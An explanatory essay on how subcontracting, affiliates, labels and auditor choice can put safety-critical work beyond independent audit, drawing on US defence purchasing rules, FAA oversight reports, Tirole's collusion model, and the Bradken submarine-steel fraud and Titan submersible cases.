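# How contracting can take safety-critical work outside independent audit

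## What is an independent audit of safety-critical work, and what gives the auditor authority?

An independent audit is a check by a body that neither did the work being checked nor answers to those who did. It matters most for safety-critical work, meaning work whose failure could cause death, the loss of a ship, aircraft or other system, or comparably severe harm. Welding a submarine's hull is safety-critical work, and so is calculating how thick the hull plate must be.

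Auditors can examine only what their authority covers. Most large firms buy some of their safety-critical parts and services from other companies, which buy from others in turn, and share work with companies under the same ownership. This work can fall outside an auditor's authority, sometimes without anyone intending it. The problem has arisen in shipbuilding, nuclear power, aviation, banking and building control, and now arises for companies that develop artificial intelligence. Some of the clearest definitions come from US government purchasing, whose rules are public and unusually detailed.

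### The work and the firms that do it

The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), which governs US government purchasing, has no general definition of safety-critical work in its quality rules, but the term "critical item" comes close. Schwabe's *Part 46* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the old and rewritten rules, reports that a critical item is one whose failure is likely to create hazardous or unsafe conditions for people who use, maintain or depend on it, or to prevent an agency from performing a vital mission. This is broader than safety because a mission can fail without hurting anyone. It is also narrower, because it leaves out items whose failure could create a hazard but probably wouldn't, and because "item" suggests a physical object, so whether a design calculation or a software test counts is open to argument.

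The prime contractor is the firm that holds the contract with the final customer. It hires first-tier subcontractors, which hire second-tier subcontractors, and so on. NAVSEA's *Contractor Purchasing Systems and Subcontract Consent* (2024), a chapter of the manual for the US Navy offices that supervise shipbuilding, defines a subcontractor as any business that provides goods or services for the prime or for another subcontractor. This definition covers firms at every tier, including a foundry three tiers below the prime.

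Two companies are affiliates if one controls the other or the same owner controls both. In the FAR's rules on debarment (the exclusion of a firm from government contracts), *9.403 Definitions* counts the power to control, even if no one uses it. Signs of control include interlocking management or ownership, shared facilities and common use of employees. Another sign, evidently meant to catch barred firms that reopen under a new name, is a business that appears after a contractor's debarment with much the same managers, owners or principal employees.

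Affiliates are awkward to audit because they are legally separate companies but may work as one organisation. The Navy's definitions for NAVSEA allow "contractor" to mean the whole organisation or a separate part that does its own purchasing, such as an affiliate, division or plant. "Subcontract" can include a transfer of commercial items between affiliates. The manual also calls for a particularly thorough review where a prime contractor and its subcontractor have ownership ties, on the grounds that such ties may prevent free competition or raise prices.

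### Three kinds of audit

*Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), the standard guidance from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), defines an audit as a systematic, independent and documented process in which auditors obtain objective evidence and judge how far it meets a set of requirements, called the audit criteria. Auditors classify audits by who conducts them.

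An internal, or first-party, audit is a firm's check on itself. *What Is Auditing?*, an explainer from the American quality-management association ASQ, says the auditors are employees with no vested interest in the results for the area they examine. They can also be outside consultants. ANSI, the American standards institute, still classes a consultant's audit as internal when the consultant acts on the organisation's behalf, so hiring a consultant does not make the audit independent.

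In a second-party audit, a customer, or someone it hires, checks a supplier's work against what the supplier promised. ASQ notes that contract law governs these audits. A third-party auditor, such as a certification body or a regulator, is outside the customer-supplier relationship. ISO classes statutory and regulatory audits as third-party audits. Third-party audits can lead to a certificate, a licence or a fine.

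The word "independent" covers very different degrees of separation in these sources. ERA, the European Union's railway agency, accepts that auditors can demonstrate independence by having no responsibility for the activity they audit. Under the 2018 edition of the ISO guidelines, auditors were to be independent of the activity wherever practicable, though internal auditors in small organisations might not achieve this. By that standard, a quality inspector employed by a shipyard is independent of the welding shop. But she still answers to the managers who need the hull finished, so her check is not an independent audit in the stricter sense given at the start.

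Audits by customers are harder to classify. A navy that inspects its shipyard did none of the work and does not answer to the yard, so its inspection passes the stricter test, even though auditors would call it a second-party audit. A yard that inspects its casting supplier also passes the test in relation to that supplier. But the yard will sell the finished hull as its own work, and a bad finding delays its delivery, so to the navy, the yard's audit looks much more like a firm checking itself.

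### Statute and contract

An auditor needs the right to enter a workshop, read the furnace records or test a part. That right comes from a statute or a contract, and who employs the auditor does not determine which.

A statute can require every shipbuilder, or everyone who makes a given part, to admit inspectors, even if they have never dealt with the government. It can make refusal an offence or a ground for revoking a licence. Its wording and national borders limit its reach. An act that names "shipbuilders" leaves out a foundry that supplies them unless its definitions include suppliers, and inspectors ordinarily cannot enter premises in another country without that country's consent.

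A contract binds only those who signed it, a principle lawyers call privity. Within that limit, the parties can agree to tests that no statute mentions, and their agreement can cover their business across borders. The sanctions are commercial. The customer can reject the goods, withhold payment or sue, but it can take these steps only against the firm it contracted with.

Government inspectors often rely on contracts too. Under the FAR's quality rules, as Schwabe sets them out, agencies must ensure that no contract prevents the Government from performing inspection. The rule binds the agencies, and the shipyard takes on its own duties to the inspector through the contract it signs. Similarly, a private certification body normally works under an agreement with the firm it audits, and the firm can end that agreement if it is willing to lose the certificate.

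Privity explains why a customer's rights weaken down a supply chain. The navy has a contract with the yard but not with the yard's suppliers, and US officials are careful to keep it that way. According to NAVSEA, contracting officers will not consent to a subcontract that obliges them to deal directly with the subcontractor. When government inspectors need to visit a subcontractor's plant, the long-standing practice under the FAR has been to ask the prime contractor to arrange access, and to word everything so that no contract arises between the Government and the subcontractor. Officials who give orders directly to a subcontractor risk claims for extra cost from both the subcontractor and the prime.

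The usual remedy is the flow-down clause, a term that a firm must repeat in its contracts with its own subcontractors. NAVSEA advises that each subcontract should contain all clauses the prime contract requires. Textron Systems' *General Provisions (Fixed Price Subcontracts)*, written for a US Navy landing craft called the Ship to Shore Connector, incorporate government clauses by reference and redefine the parties. Unless a listing specifies otherwise, "Contractor" means the seller, "Contracting Officer" means the buyer, "Subcontractor" means the next tier down, and "Government" also includes the buyer. Under these substitutions, a clause that lets the Government inspect would let both the Government and Textron inspect. Textron would also make any decision that the original clause gave to a public official.

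Clauses also differ in how far down the chain of subcontractors they apply. In archived purchase terms for the Polar Security Cutter, a US Coast Guard icebreaker, Bollinger Shipyards listed a clause on identity checks that covered all subcontracts whose staff needed routine access to federal facilities or information systems. Another clause, on reporting executive pay and subcontract awards, applied only to first-tier subcontracts above $30,000. Neither clause concerns safety, but an inspection clause can also be limited to the first tier. A clause meant for every tier reaches the lowest one only if each buyer in the chain copies it into its own subcontracts.

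The American text is also changing. An older section of the FAR made contractors responsible for ensuring that their vendors of raw materials, parts and components had an acceptable quality control system. That section is empty in the rewritten version that Schwabe compares, though individual contracts may still impose the duty. The rewrite is not final, but Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026), another law firm's analysis, reports that nearly all federal agencies have adopted the interim model text. Formal proposals of 18 September 2026 include the part on subcontracting, but there is no date for final rules.

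### Five things to which audit scope can attach

Audit scope is the set of firms, sites, products and activities that an auditor is entitled to examine. ISO uses the term slightly differently, to mean the extent and boundaries of a particular audit, including the physical and virtual locations, functions, organisational units, activities, processes and period it covers. ISO's guidelines do not give anyone a right of entry. An auditor may plan to examine less than its authority allows, but cannot enforce an audit that goes beyond that authority.

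Whoever writes an auditor's authority has to decide what defines its scope. To compare the options, suppose a shipyard is building a submarine for its country's navy. The pressure hull, the inner shell that withstands the sea at depth, needs a cast steel fitting where a pipe passes through it. The yard orders a complete hull section from a fabricator, its first-tier subcontractor. The fabricator orders the finished fitting from a second-tier machine shop, which buys the raw casting from a third-tier foundry. All four firms are in the same country.

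The yard also has a sister company abroad, whose engineers calculate the stress that the fitting must bear. They work under a general arrangement within the group, with no purchase order. Either a porous casting or a mistaken calculation could flood the boat.

| Scope attaches to | Sample wording | Whom it would reach | What it leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| A legal entity | "The shipyard company" | The yard, at all its sites and for all its customers | The fabricator, machine shop, foundry and sister company |
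| A contract | "Work under the navy's contract" | The yard's work on this submarine, and each lower tier whose subcontract repeats the clause | The yard's other work, every tier below a missing clause, and probably the sister company |
| A site | "The yard's premises" | Everyone who works there, including subcontractors' staff | The casting and machining, the fabricator's workshop and the office abroad |
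| A product | "The hull fitting, wherever made" | The foundry, machine shop, fabricator and yard, for their work on the fitting | Their other products, and the sister company unless "product" includes the design |
| An activity | "Casting and stress calculation for pressure hulls" | The foundry and the sister company | Machining, welding and anything else not on the list |

Defining an audit's scope by legal entity makes the scope certain, because a company register shows where the company begins and ends, but it also leaves out work done by other companies. A definition of affiliates like the one in the debarment rules would bring in the sister company but not the foundry, which has no ownership tie to the yard.

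The scope of a review can depend on contract details unrelated to danger. For example, when NAVSEA reviews how Navy shipbuilders buy from their suppliers, it leaves out subcontracts that serve only competitively awarded fixed-price contracts or contracts for commercial items, if the paperwork can be separated. These reviews concern purchasing, not safety, but the same rule in a safety audit would cover one casting and exclude an identical one because of how the Navy had priced the submarines they were for.

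Site scope covers people whom entity scope misses, such as a subcontractor's welders working inside the yard. NAVSEA uses site scope when it approves a purchasing system. The approval names the plant or plants where the review took place and applies to federal contracts there. Site scope doesn't fit online work well. The 2026 edition of the ISO guidelines covers virtual locations, where people work online regardless of their physical location, at greater length. If the yard and its sister company keep their calculations in a shared online workspace, an audit authority could name that workspace as a site.

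An audit scope defined by product or by activity follows the work across company boundaries, but the two kinds of scope produce different evidence. ASQ distinguishes a product audit, which examines whether an item conforms to its specification, from a process audit, which checks an operation against limits such as time, temperature, pressure and composition. An auditor with rights over the fitting alone could measure and X-ray it at the yard without learning how the foundry had heat-treated it. An auditor with rights over the activity could watch the heat treatment at the foundry, but only if someone had disclosed which foundry was doing the work.

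None of these wordings gives the auditor the authority to enforce it. If the navy's contract defines the scope as "the hull fitting, wherever made", the foundry can still turn the inspector away, because it never signed that contract. Access by contract requires a matching clause in three more agreements: the yard's with the fabricator, the fabricator's with the machine shop, and the machine shop's with the foundry. A statute could provide the same access with one definition broad enough to include makers of hull castings, but it would not give access to the sister company's office abroad. For that office, the navy would do better to have the yard promise to hand over the calculations and the records behind them, though the yard can keep that promise only if its parent company cooperates.

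## How can contracting take work outside an auditor's reach?

The navy buying a submarine from the invented shipyard can lose oversight of safety-critical work in at least six ways. Two kinds of rule address most of them. Licensing rules allow only approved people or firms to do a given kind of work, and routing rules require work to pass through a named body or approval step before anyone may use it. Much of the evidence comes from American aviation, where government auditors have spent more than twenty years examining how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) oversees aircraft makers, airlines and repair shops.

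### Audit rights stop at the first tier

If the navy defines the scope of its audits by contract, its inspectors may be able to enter the fabricator's workshop but not the machine shop or foundry further down the supply chain. Access to those sites depends on a flow-down clause, which every buyer in the chain has to copy into its own contracts with suppliers.

Small omissions add up quickly. Suppose each contract has a 0.9 probability, an invented figure, of passing on the navy's audit rights. Three handovers separate the yard from the foundry, so the rights reach the foundry with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.73. If the submarine has 200 castings from third-tier foundries, the navy should expect to have no audit rights over about 54 of them. Keeping that loss to 5 percent would require each handover to succeed about 98.3 percent of the time. This calculation assumes that buyers' omissions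 are independent of each other. But a fabricator may use one template for all its orders, and if the template lacks the audit clause, the navy would lose its rights over all of that fabricator's suppliers at once.

The US Department of Transportation's internal auditor, the Office of Inspector General (2024), described a similar weakness at Boeing. Boeing puts its quality requirements into contracts and purchase-order notes, and expects its direct suppliers to pass them down to their own suppliers. In at least two cases, suppliers rejected the requirements and went on making parts without following Boeing's processes. FAA inspectors did not know which suppliers Boeing used, either direct or lower-tier. A senior inspector had listed more than 700 direct suppliers and ranked them for audit, but the list included no lower-tier firms.

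An inspector needs both the right to enter a foundry and a way to find it. Licensing the foundries that cast hull fittings would help with both, because a foundry would have to accept inspection to get approval, and the register of approved foundries would show its location.

### An approved firm signs for an unapproved firm's work

Suppose the navy has approved the fabricator to weld hull sections. The fabricator's welders are busy, so it sends one section to an unapproved workshop, takes it back and signs the weld record itself. An auditor who examines only the fabricator as a legal entity will find qualified welders and well-kept equipment there, though neither was involved in welding that section.

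US airlines did something close to this, largely within the rules. FAA regulations let uncertified repair shops work on airliners as long as certified mechanics approved the repairs and the airline oversaw the work. The DOT Office of Inspector General's *Review of Air Carriers' Use of Non-Certificated Repair Facilities* (2005) reported that airlines had moved from using these shops for minor and emergency repairs to using them for scheduled and critical maintenance. The FAA had been unaware of this, according to Scovel's (2009) testimony to Congress as inspector general, *Actions Needed To Improve Safety Oversight and Security at Aircraft Repair Stations*. His office used the records of three airlines to identify 21 uncertified facilities whose work was critical to airworthiness. Two of the ten uncertified facilities that auditors visited each consisted of one mechanic with a truck and basic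 tools.

The mechanics who signed for these repairs held FAA certificates, but the shops had none of the other safeguards the FAA requires of a certified station. These include a quality control system, recurring training and, at domestic stations, supervisors and inspectors who monitor the work as it happens. The Center for Public Integrity, an American investigative news organisation, reports that the use of uncertified shops contributed to the Air Midwest crash of January 2003, which killed 21 people.

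The remedy is a licensing rule that covers doing the work as well as signing for it. *Contract maintenance*, the repair-station rule in the eCFR (the online code of US federal regulations), allows a certified station to use an uncertified outsider only if the outsider follows an equivalent quality control system, the station remains directly in charge, and the station verifies the work by test or inspection. A station may not provide only the final approval for a complete aircraft, engine or propeller that someone else has maintained.

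Airlines have had a matching duty since 2015, when the FAA issued a rule to carry out an Act of Congress. Under the airline version of eCFR's *Contract maintenance*, an airline must be directly in charge of the safety-related work it contracts out. It must also give the FAA the name and street address of every maintenance provider, with the type of work done at each address, and update the list monthly.

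"Directly in charge" is a fairly loose standard. The airline's representative need not watch the work but must be available for consultation, and FAA guidance allows a broad reading of this, including contact by high-resolution photograph. A photograph of a hull weld would not show a cavity inside it. Enforcement is also unsettled. AIN's *Latest DOT IG Audit Underway of FAA Repair Station Oversight* (2026) describes the third in a series of congressionally ordered audits of how consistently the FAA applies its policies on repair stations and two kinds of design approval.

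### The work sits in an affiliate, or a group divides itself

The shipyard's sister company abroad calculates the stress on the hull fitting, so an audit right limited to the shipyard's own company or site doesn't cover that work. Requiring the calculation to go to a design authority chosen by the navy before the foundry pours any metal works better here than a wider right of entry, because the requirement applies whichever company in the group produced the calculation.

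Owners can also avoid oversight that depends on company size by splitting their workforce among several companies. If a statute covered foundries with at least 250 employees, an owner with 600 employees in one company would fall outside it by dividing them equally among three. The usual solution is to count the employees of affiliated companies together, using a test of control like the one in the US debarment rules, before deciding who needs a licence or an inspection.

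Dividing a group can also increase scrutiny. The DOT Office of Inspector General's *Assessment of FAA's Risk-Based System for Overseeing Aircraft Manufacturers' Suppliers* (2008) reports that the FAA required its inspectors to conduct at most four supplier audits for each manufacturer it rated. The assessment also reports that the FAA rated one manufacturer's seven divisions separately and carried out 99 audits of that manufacturer's suppliers over four years, compared with 14 for another manufacturer that had over 50% more supplier facilities. Splitting a group therefore increases audits if the rule sets a quota for each unit, but reduces them if the rule exempts small units.

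### Someone gives the work a label that is out of scope

When an audit's scope is defined by product or activity, the firm under audit often decides which category its work falls into. The fabricator could order the hull fitting as a commercial item. The yard could have a fitting cast for a research trial and later install it in a boat. Firms can also label people, as the operator of the submersible Titan did when it called its paying passengers "mission specialists".

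Regulators themselves sometimes define the category badly. Airlines had to give the FAA a list of the repair stations that did their "substantial maintenance". As Scovel told Congress, the definition included aircraft painting but omitted some critical components, such as landing gear. Airlines could therefore give very different accounts of where critical repairs took place, and the FAA was less able to judge the risk.

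A better definition is based on what could happen if the work goes wrong. The airline rule in the eCFR covers essential maintenance that could endanger the aircraft if done improperly or with the wrong parts. Someone still has to judge which jobs those are, and the firm paying for the work may count too few. The rule therefore also covers all regularly scheduled maintenance and all required inspection items, which an auditor can check against a list. For the submarine, a rule at installation would add protection by keeping every fitting out of the hull until the navy's engineers have confirmed its category, whatever the buyer wrote on the order.

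### The audited firm chooses or changes its auditor

Setting an auditor's scope by contract can fail because the audited firm can end the contract. If the foundry dislikes a certification body's finding, it can hire another body. The new auditor may have the same rights on paper, but it may not know what its predecessor found, and it has just seen a strict auditor lose the contract.

Someone other than the foundry should appoint the auditor. The navy could assign the auditor, require its own consent before the foundry dismisses one, and have the outgoing auditor hand over all open findings. In a field experiment in Gujarat, India, environmental auditors reported more truthfully under a package of reforms that stopped plants from choosing and paying their own auditors.

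Public inspectors have interests of their own, however. In 2008 the DOT Office of Inspector General pointed out that when FAA inspectors rated a manufacturer's risk, they also determined their own workload. A high-risk manufacturer needed an inspection every three months and at least four supplier audits a year, while a low-risk one needed an inspection every three years and no supplier audits. A manager at one FAA office agreed that inspectors might have an incentive to rate risks lower. Separate inspectors had given one engine maker a different rating in each of four years. The ratings were inconsistent even though government inspectors made them, but nobody had shown that workload caused the differences.

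### The auditor relies on the supplier's records

Audit rights that cover a part but not its testing can leave the auditor checking the supplier's account of its own work. An auditor with rights over a hull fitting, for example, can ask for its strength test, but the foundry or a laboratory under the same ownership may have cut the sample, run the test and written up the result. Staff at Bradken, a foundry that cast steel for US Navy submarines, falsified test results for years.

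Many of the aircraft suppliers that the DOT Office of Inspector General and its consultants visited for the 2008 assessment relied on such records. Fourteen of 21 did not regularly visit their own suppliers, and relied on questionnaires those suppliers filled in about themselves or on a standard quality certificate. At one supplier, the auditors noticed that the operator had not approved the records of a welding operation. The operator then signed them in front of the auditors without carrying out the inspections.

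Honest records also don't help if nobody reads them. Boeing requires a first article inspection, in which a manufacturer checks a part from its first production run against every design requirement. The DOT Office of Inspector General found a complete inspection for only one of seven Boeing 787 fuselage sections. One supplier attempted the inspection twice and recorded failures on about 56 percent and 99 percent of the characteristics inspected. The FAA did not require its inspectors to look at these reports, and the FAA manager for 787 production did not know that Boeing had used sections without complete inspections.

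A routing rule can make the test independent of the supplier. The foundry would send its sample to a laboratory that the navy chooses, and the laboratory would report directly to the navy. Alternatively, a navy inspector would select the sample and watch the test. The laboratory must also pass the control test for affiliates, because otherwise the foundry's owner could buy the laboratory.

### A principal, a supervisor and an agent

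Several of these failures involve a firm that is supposed to check another but has reasons not to report what it finds. The standard economic account is *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, a 1985 working paper by the economist Jean Tirole that appeared in a journal in 1986. In its model, an agent works for a principal, who pays for the work but cannot see how much effort the agent makes. A supervisor sees some of that effort and reports to the principal. One of Tirole's examples is a government agency, a contractor and a subcontractor, which for the submarine would be the navy, the yard and the fabricator.

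Suppose first that the navy can see every payment between the yard and the fabricator. It pays the yard a fixed fee for supervision, whatever the yard reports. The yard then gains nothing by lying, so the navy can base the fabricator's pay on the yard's honest reports. The only extra cost is the yard's fee.

The result changes if the yard and the fabricator can make arrangements the navy cannot see or control. Tirole considers a supervisor who samples an agent's output for faulty pieces and can report fewer than it found. The principal sees only that the pieces have arrived. It pays the supervisor, who later signs a separate contract with the agent. The principal wants to pay less when the supervisor reports faults, and hopes the supervisor will pass the cut on to the agent. But the supervisor and the agent can write their contract so that both earn more when the supervisor reports no faults.

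In an invented example, the navy pays the yard 100 for a hull section with a clean report and 70 for one with reported faults. The yard passes half of any reduction on to the fabricator. Reporting a fault costs each of them 15, so both prefer to hide it. A different split would change how much each gains by hiding the fault, but together they would still gain 30. In Tirole's example, the principal learns nothing from the reports and would do better not to hire a supervisor.

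The two firms may also face a chance of discovery. If they care only about average profits, and hiding a fault costs nothing to arrange, colluding is profitable when their joint gain of 30 exceeds the chance of discovery times their joint penalty. With a penalty of 200, the break-even chance is 15 percent. Hiding the fault is profitable at a 10 percent chance of discovery, where the expected penalty is 20, but not at 20 percent, where it is 40. The navy therefore has a reason to retest some castings at random even when every report is clean.

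Tirole describes two situations in which supervision keeps its value. In one, the principal can observe some outcome that depends on quality and can tie the supervisor's pay to it. In the other, the supervisor doesn't mind risk and bears all the financial gains and losses. Neither situation fits a submarine hull well. A porous casting may be discovered only after years at sea, and the loss of a boat and its crew could cost more than the yard can pay.

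In Tirole's example, the supervisor looks and then misreports. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, later added a bargain made before the supervisor looks, in which the agent pays the supervisor not to look. This would leave no false report for anyone to find. Faure-Grimaud, Laffont and Martimort, in *A theory of supervision with endogenous transaction costs*, show that how hard it is to collude depends on how much is at stake, how accurate the supervision is and how much the supervisor dislikes risk.

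Tirole expected most hidden transfers to take forms other than money. Between a yard and a fabricator, they might be future orders or patience over a late delivery. He also argued that long relationships make such bargains easier to enforce, which gives principals a reason to rotate supervisors. Rotation helps if the navy decides when to change auditors, but a foundry with that power could use it to punish an honest auditor.

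The supervisor in Tirole's model only supervises, while a shipyard also builds and sells the submarine, so it may hide the fabricator's faults even without a favour in return. His evidence that supervisors side with the people below them includes studies of foremen in two French public organisations, a setting quite different from a supply chain. He noted that US officials restrict how prime contractors choose subcontractors, as his theory would predict, but conceded that they may simply want the contractors to supervise harder.

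### Evasion and unintended loss of oversight

Unlike collusion, much of the lost oversight in aviation seems to have been unplanned. According to the DOT Office of Inspector General, aircraft makers turned to outside suppliers to share costs and risks and to develop aircraft faster. Some also did so to win orders. To sell its 747 to Air China, for example, Boeing had to have at least part of the aircraft made or assembled in China. Scovel testified that airlines outsourced repairs to save money or to obtain specialist skills. The outsourced share of major airlines' maintenance spending rose from 37 percent in 1996 to 64 percent in 2008.

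Contracted work could escape FAA inspection without an airline or manufacturer hiding anything, because the agency was slow to shift its inspections to contractors. In 2002 it inspected one airline's in-house maintenance 400 times and its outsourced maintenance seven times, although outsourced work made up 44 percent of the airline's maintenance costs. The DOT Office of Inspector General's *Review of Air Carriers' Use of Aircraft Repair Stations* (2003) found undetected problems at 86 percent of the repair stations visited. At one FAA office, a manager who lacked the travel money to audit a sample of foreign suppliers told inspectors to pick local ones instead.

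The loss of oversight looks the same from outside whether or not a firm intended it, so investigators would need other evidence of intent. If the yard moved its casting to a new foundry a month after an inspector rejected a batch, that is more suspicious than a move made when its furnace was full. The yard's bids and production schedules from the time would show whether it was short of capacity, or whether it paid more for a less capable supplier. Investigators could also check whether the yard named the new foundry to the navy and offered access, or left it off the list. With size thresholds, they could count firms on either side of the threshold. If a cluster of foundries with 240 to 249 employees appeared only after the 250-employee rule came in, that would suggest owners were responding to the rule.

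Forged records are strong evidence that someone meant to deceive, but not that the firm outsourced the work for that purpose. The suppliers who rejected Boeing's requirements acted deliberately too, but they refused openly, so the refusal concealed nothing from Boeing.

FAA inspectors told the DOT Office of Inspector General that Boeing can change its task schedules without notice, and inspectors seldom audit outside the first shift on weekdays. A schedule change can therefore move a task out of their sight. These facts don't establish whether Boeing moves tasks because of audits or for other reasons, but comparing how often it moved tasks on audit days and on other days would help to show which.

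A firm's reasons for contracting out work can also change. A yard might first use an outside foundry because its own furnace is full, then learn that inspectors never visit the foundry, and keep sending work there for that reason once its furnace is free. Investigators who examined only the first order would find an honest explanation, so they would also need the papers for each renewal.

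## What happened in shipyards and at sea when contracted or affiliated work escaped inspection?

Official investigations examined a foundry that sold substandard steel for US Navy submarines, a submersible that imploded on its way to the wreck of the Titanic, and a crane collision at a Korean shipyard. They give a fairly full account of who did the work in each case, who was meant to check it, what the checkers could see and how the fault came to light.

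### Bradken's steel tests

Bradken Inc. was the US Navy's leading supplier of high-yield steel castings, which can bear heavy stress before they bend permanently. The prime contractors, Electric Boat and Newport News Shipbuilding, used castings from Bradken's foundry in Tacoma, Washington, to make submarine hulls, according to the public radio station KNKX (2022). Bradken billed the shipbuilders directly, which made it a first-tier subcontractor.

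The Navy required the steel to meet standards of strength and toughness so that it would not fail in, for example, a collision. Bradken's own laboratory tested the steel, and when steel failed, the director of metallurgy, Elaine Thomas, falsified the results. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former lab director sentenced to prison for falsifying results of steel testing* (2022) reports false results for more than 240 "productions of steel", about half of the castings Bradken made for the Navy. The fraud lasted 32 years and affected 30 submarines. The Maritime Executive, a shipping publication, reports that Thomas admitted falsifying a test of the steel's resistance to cracking in extreme cold.

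The shipbuilders received steel whose records showed no problems. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Bradken Inc. pays $10.8 million to settle False Claims Act allegations* (2020) describes the Government's claim in the civil case that Bradken billed the shipbuilders as if the castings met the military specification, which led the shipbuilders to bill the Navy for substandard parts. Neither announcement describes any inspection at the foundry by the shipbuilders or the Navy. They may have had no right to retest the steel, or had the right and seldom used it. Either way, the fraud happened only one contract away from the prime contractors, so a long chain of subcontractors did not hide it.

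A few outside tests would probably have exposed the fraud. If each test had an even chance of sampling a falsified production, five tests would have had only about a 3 percent chance of all missing it (0.5^5). This assumes that the testers chose castings at random and that bad steel would have failed a second test, though steel close to the limit might have passed.

In May 2017 a laboratory employee discovered the fraud after noticing altered test cards and other discrepancies in the records. Court filings show no evidence that Bradken's management knew before then, although the fraud had continued for nine years after Bradken bought the foundry in 2008. Bradken was a subsidiary of an Australian company that belonged to Hitachi Construction Machinery, but neither announcement connects this ownership with the fraud.

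For most of the fraud's history, one Bradken employee deceived the firm along with its customers. This was not collusion as Tirole described it, in which a supervisor and an agent agree to deceive the principal. The sentencing judge called it "a crime of pride and ego". After the discovery, Bradken told the Navy about the discrepancies but then made misleading statements suggesting that they were not the result of fraud. It later admitted that these statements had hindered the Navy's investigation and its efforts to deal with the risk.

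Bradken paid $10,896,924 to settle the civil claims. It also accepted a deferred prosecution agreement, under which the Government would drop a criminal charge after three years if the company complied. Thomas pleaded guilty to major fraud. The maximum penalty, according to the U.S. Department of Justice, was ten years in prison and a $1 million fine. In February 2022 the judge sentenced her to 30 months and fined her $50,000. By then the Navy had spent nearly $14 million, about $3 million more than the civil settlement, on assessing the parts and the danger to the submarines. This included 50,000 hours of engineering work.

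Bradken's reforms included an audit and risk committee, a laboratory information system with anti-fraud controls, and new staff to oversee laboratory testing. These would make it harder for another laboratory director to act alone, but they are still internal checks. Bradken also signed a compliance agreement with the Navy and agreed to describe its failures in a trade publication so that other contractors could learn from them.

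### The construction of Titan

The submersible Titan had no outside inspector. OceanGate, Inc., of Washington State, owned it, and a wholly owned Bahamian subsidiary, OceanGate Expeditions, Ltd, operated it. No country had registered it, and no classification society (a private body that sets technical rules for ships and surveys them) had certified it. On 18 June 2023, Titan imploded about 3,350 metres down in the North Atlantic, killing all five people on board.

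The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Marine transportation safety investigation report M23A0169* (2026) concludes that the pressure hull most likely failed at the carbon-fibre cylinder that formed its middle section. Builders of deep-diving submersibles typically use steel or titanium instead. OceanGate contracted out much of the work on the cylinder. Electroimpact Inc. made it in five layers, and Janicki Industries Inc. cured them. Some of the carbon-fibre plies came out wavy, and OceanGate ground down the raised areas, which cut through fibres.

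Several contractors noticed problems or asked for more checks. A structural analyst told OceanGate that its calculations rested on theoretical values and that it should test the material's actual strength, but the investigators' review of documents indicates that OceanGate never did. The company that made the first viewport rated it for a depth of about 650 metres, roughly a sixth of the depth of the Titanic. It recommended that OceanGate also order a certified viewport, but OceanGate declined to save money. The viewport does not seem to have caused the implosion. OceanGate had also rejected curing the cylinder in layers as too expensive, but it accepted the method after Electroimpact insisted and agreed to cover the cost.

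These contractors advised a customer that was free to ignore them, and an employee had even less protection. In January 2018 OceanGate's director of operations inspected the first version of Titan and reported, among other faults, visible voids in pieces cut from the ends of its cylinder. He met with the chief executive the next day, and OceanGate then dismissed him. He later complained to the US workplace safety agency.

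A classification society could have required OceanGate to answer such reports before certifying the hull. OceanGate discussed certification with the society DNV from 2016, and in April 2019 it invited a surveyor from Lloyd's Register, another society, to watch a dive to 4,000 metres. Neither led to certification. In a 2019 blog post, OceanGate argued that societies often took years to approve new designs, and that briefing outsiders on every innovation was "an anathema to rapid innovation".

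The investigators later tested a piece trimmed from the end of the second cylinder, the one that imploded. Its strength around the cylinder's circumference gave a safety factor (the ratio of strength to expected load) of 1.11. This was below the minimum of 1.25 that OceanGate had set for itself, having earlier used an American engineering standard with a minimum of 1.5. One end piece may not represent the whole cylinder, but it was trimmed during construction, so an outside laboratory could have run a similar test before Titan took anyone to the wreck.

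Titan's own instruments also recorded a change. On an undamaged hull, strain should rise in a straight line with depth. On a dive in August 2021, one gauge showed strain rising 21 percent faster between 10 and 300 metres than over the dive as a whole. On 15 July 2022, people on board heard a loud bang as Titan surfaced. OceanGate had not inspected the hull thoroughly by the dive on 19 July, when the difference was 98 percent. The company had this evidence for almost a year before the implosion, but no regulator or classification society was reviewing its records.

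### Company structure, registration and labels in the Titan case

OceanGate's division into parent and subsidiary seems to have contributed little to Titan's lack of oversight. The Bahamian subsidiary signed the charter for Titan's support ship, the Polar Prince. If the American parent had signed the charter and operated Titan, the submersible would still have been unregistered, and Canadian officials would have had the same reasons for not inspecting it. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada found that the company's "structure and composition" hindered its management of risk, but it meant that decisions were concentrated in the chief executive and that the company had too few experts. It did not blame the legal separation of the two companies.

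The lack of registration mattered much more. In Canada, registration brings a vessel into the regulatory system, and the regulator, Transport Canada, doesn't look for unregistered vessels. OceanGate began to register the first version of Titan in the Bahamas in August 2019. The Bahamian authority replied that the submersible would need certification from a classification society, and OceanGate did not pursue the application further. If it had completed the registration, a society would have had to examine the hull.

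Registering Titan in another country might have achieved much less. Some countries have few rules for submersibles, and an owner may be able to avoid oversight by registering one as a workboat. Titan's lack of a flag also went unnoticed, and a briefing note from a Canadian marine security centre wrongly described the submersible as American-flagged. According to the Associated Press' *Titan submersible disaster CEO could have been charged criminally if he survived*, the US Coast Guard's 2025 report found that an OceanGate lawyer had falsely told a federal court in Virginia that Titan was on the Bahamian register.

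The labels seem to have had more effect in the United States than in Canada. The Coast Guard concluded that OceanGate called its passengers "mission specialists" to avoid the rules for small passenger vessels and present its submersibles as research vessels. Former mission specialists and employees told investigators that people took part only for the ride. According to the Associated Press, OceanGate had plenty of warning that its classifications were fraudulent. In 2017 a Coast Guard Reserve officer hired by the company told its chief executive, Stockton Rush, that the planned Titanic dives would be illegal.

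Canadian officials relied less on the label. OceanGate had told Transport Canada's policy branch that the people on its expeditions were either paid employees or paying passengers, and in August 2022 the regional marine safety office noted that Titan carried paying passengers. Transport Canada's own classification of Titan did more than the label to prevent an inspection. The department regarded Titan as part of its support ship's cargo, and the department's marine safety staff were unsure whether the law treated a submersible as a vessel.

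The research label made it easier for OceanGate to operate in Canada. In 2022 the Canadian foreign ministry approved OceanGate's application to conduct marine research, after the Bahamas agreed to act as sponsor. The application also helped foreign participants enter the country under pandemic restrictions. In 2023, at OceanGate's request, the border agency issued a permit for scientific expeditions that allowed the company to use Titan in Canadian waters.

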